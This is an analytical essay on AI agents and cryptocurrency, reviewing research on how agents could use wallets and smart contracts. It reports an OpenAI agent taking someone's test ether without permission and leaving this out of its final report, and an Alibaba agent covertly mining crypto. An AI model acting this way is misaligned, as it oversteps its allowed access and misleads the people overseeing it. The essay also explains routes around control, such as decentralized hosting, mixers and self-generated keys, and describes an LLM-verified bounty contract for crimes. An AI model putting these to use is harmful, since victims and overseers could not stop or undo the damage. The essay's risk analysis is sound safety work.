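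Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes the model's recorded reasoning, which includes the question of whether using the funds was ethical and the conclusion that they were effectively abandoned and worthless. The agent's final report didn't mention the borrowed wallet. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* says that the agent hid what it had done. That goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the omission could have had another cause.

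OpenAI discovered the incident three months later, on 25 September, after expanding its monitoring. The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* adds that the wallet's owner remains unidentified and that OpenAI redacted the amount.

The case shows that an agent can get a wallet without its developer providing one, and that a model may rely on its own opinion about harm instead of getting the owner's permission. It is much weaker evidence that agents try to escape their developers' control. The model spent the test ether on the task OpenAI had given it, and there is no sign in these accounts that it tried to keep any or to move elsewhere.

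Marino and Juels mention another case, in which Alibaba researchers found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to. Mining means earning coins by having computers do calculations for a blockchain. This case is closer to the fear of a runaway agent, because the agent was covertly seeking a resource with many uses. But a runaway agent would also have to use its money to buy computing power elsewhere, and Marino and Juels don't report that the Alibaba agent spent any coins or tried to copy itself.

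An agent may not need money. Engadget lists Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and RubyGems, a software registry, among recent victims of rogue agents. An agent that can break into other people's computers has less need to rent them, so denying it a wallet wouldn't be much of a defence.

### Harm that outlasts the agent

Marino and Juels (2025, revised 2026) argue that agents with access to cryptocurrency and smart contracts can do harm that people will struggle to stop or undo. Their claim doesn't depend on the whole escape argument being right. In their main example, an operator tells an agent to increase its holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract.

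They trace the danger to four properties of blockchains. Sovereignty means that no bank or government can halt the scheme's payments. Immutability means that nobody can delete the contract or return what the victims have paid. Pseudonymity makes it hard to find out whose scheme it is, since addresses carry no names. Trustless transactions let strangers deal with the contract without trusting whoever is behind it, because it pays out automatically.

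These properties lead to three kinds of harm, which the paper calls autonomy, anonymity and automaticity. Autonomy means that people may be unable to stop or reverse what the agent does on a blockchain. The pyramid scheme can keep attracting victims after someone turns the agent off. Anonymity makes it difficult to link the scheme to the agent, or to tell how many other agents run similar schemes. An agent trading to raise money for something worse would look like any other trader.

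Automatic contracts guarantee payment, which makes it easier to recruit helpers. In one example, the agent bets on the deaths of politicians and then publishes a contract that offers a bounty for killing them. Someone might claim the bounty long after the agent is gone.

In this example the developer may be able to stop the agent at any time, but she can't stop the contract. That is a more immediate worry than agents renting their own servers, because the agent needs to make only one harmful transaction before anyone notices.

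Marino and Juels go further and argue that the ability to use cryptocurrency should itself count as a dangerous capability, the term evaluators use for skills that suggest a model could do great harm. They reason that an agent can use cryptocurrency to buy many other things, including servers for copies of itself, stolen passwords, disinformation and weapons. This seems too broad, because creating an address is so easy that nearly every capable model would qualify, and the label would do little to identify the dangerous ones. A better warning sign would be the ability to earn a significant sum, or to find criminals who deliver what they promise.

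### How a contract could judge a crime

A bounty contract needs a way to check whether anyone has committed the crime. Allen and colleagues explain how a language model could do this, using the example of a contract that pays for vandalizing the Washington Monument.

The would-be vandal first picks a distinctive detail, such as a giant red balloon tied to the monument. He sends the contract a scrambled version of it, which hides the detail and prevents him from changing it later. After the news reports the balloon, he reveals the original detail. The contract then uses a language model to check whether the reports mention a red balloon, and pays him if they do, because only someone who knew the plan in advance could have picked the right detail.

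The contract reaches the model through an oracle, a service that supplies contracts with outside information. The survey suggests that oracles could refuse requests that look dangerous. The model would need to see the contract's code, because a question about a red balloon looks innocent without it. Even then, the model would block some harmless requests and allow some dangerous ones, and criminals could set up an oracle that doesn't screen requests. Juels, one of the survey's two editors, is also chief scientist at Chainlink Labs, whose business is oracles, so he has both expertise and a commercial interest in the subject.

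A person could publish such a contract without using an agent, and the developer of the language model that judges the claim might never know about it.

### Remedies, and the agents they would miss

Marino and Juels call for research on several remedies, including testing. Before developers give an agent access to cryptocurrency, they should check whether it tends to create scams, hide its transactions or buy things on criminal markets. All agents, including those without a wallet, should be tested on whether they can learn to use a blockchain by themselves. The OpenAI case supports this second proposal, since that model had no funded wallet of its own.

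The paper also calls for guardrails designed for agents, such as spending limits, wallets that also require a human's signature, reversible transactions, and kill switches in the contracts that agents publish. These would apply narrowly, to avoid opposition from other blockchain users. Allen and colleagues propose similar guardrails, including "circuit breakers" that suspend an agent's permissions when its spending suddenly speeds up. They think reputation scores aren't enough, because an agent gets a bad score only after it has done damage.

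These measures work best for agents whose developers cooperate. An agent that generates its own key isn't subject to limits on a different wallet, and one that writes its own contract can leave out the kill switch. The measures would have prevented or reduced several of the losses from mistakes and prompt injection, the kinds of failure that have happened so far. They would do less against the deliberate or runaway agents that worry the researchers most.

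Monitoring could cover some of these agents. Exchanges and wallet companies could watch the addresses of known agents, and analysts could search the ledger for patterns that suggest an unknown one. Marino and Juels also propose that stablecoin issuers and other platforms ask for evidence of human approval, perhaps a fingerprint or face scan in a phone app, when a transaction looks unusual. They admit that an agent might trick people into approving without thinking.

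### What Marino and Juels concede

The paper ends with three objections that Marino and Juels consider reasonable. The most important is that blockchains are easier to control than they sound. People usually have to go through an exchange or a similar business to turn cryptocurrency into dollars, and regulators can require that business to identify its customers and block payments. The public ledger also helps investigators follow the money. Marino and Juels accept that these controls make the harms milder, and that their own remedies often rely on them.

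They reply that an agent could choose exchanges with lax checks, or use mixers, which combine many people's payments to hide who paid whom. An agent that only needs to rent servers could avoid dollars entirely if its supplier takes cryptocurrency.

A second objection is that safety training may solve the underlying problem, since an agent that reliably behaves well can do little harm with money. The incidents of 2026 give little reason to expect this, but they don't rule it out.

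The third objection is that none of this is new. People have run smart-contract pyramid schemes for years, and it makes little difference to the victims whether a person or a program wrote the contract. Marino and Juels answer that agents can operate on a larger scale, make their own mistakes and pursue goals that nobody gave them. This is a fair reason to expect more harm, but it doesn't quite establish their claim that the harm is "categorically" new. The clearest novelty is that there may be nobody to arrest when an agent runs the scheme, because a court can't convict a program. In the human case the paper cites, a court convicted a New Zealand woman over a $1.7 million crypto pyramid scheme.

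### One author, two papers

Juels co-wrote both papers, which at first seem to contradict each other. One lists autonomy among the harms of giving agents cryptocurrency, while the other describes the idea that a wallet makes an agent autonomous as a misconception.

Most of the conflict comes from two different uses of the word "autonomy". In the paper with Marino, it refers mainly to what the agent does on the blockchain, where its payments and contracts are hard to stop. In the survey, it refers to the agent's own program, which an administrator can still shut down. A developer could therefore shut down an agent while a pyramid scheme it had set up on the blockchain kept running. The papers also agree that an agent on decentralized hosting could be much harder to stop than one on an ordinary server.

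The two papers still differ in emphasis. Marino and Juels say that the three harms don't arise when agents use ordinary money, whereas the survey stresses that agents don't need a blockchain to automate payments. These claims are compatible, but the first gives readers reason to worry about the wallet, and the second more about the servers. The survey has more than two dozen authors, so it may not reflect Juels' own view on every point. In the University of Bern's announcement of the survey, he compared careless combinations of crypto and AI to "soldering Jell-O", because crypto follows exact rules and nobody fully understands AI.

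### Who is the operator?

A developer might lose control of an agent and still be held responsible for it. In the United States, under 2013 guidance from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime agency, businesses that exchange or administer virtual currency are money transmitters with legal duties, but people who only use it are not. Allen and colleagues explain that regulation has therefore concentrated on the points where people change cryptocurrency into ordinary money. An agent that holds its own key and deals only with other agents may never reach one of those points.

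FinCEN extended the category to mixers in 2019, and prosecutors in the United States and the Netherlands later pursued developers of the mixer Tornado Cash. According to the survey, prosecutors based their case on the developers' work to keep the service running, not on their having written contracts that nobody could change.

By that reasoning, a developer who pays for an agent's server and updates its code looks like its operator, even if she says it is independent. If she instead releases the agent onto decentralized hosting and walks away, and no human directs its transactions, it is unclear whom the law would apply to. That could give a developer with bad intentions a reason to give up the switch, and a careful developer who kept it would then face more legal risk.
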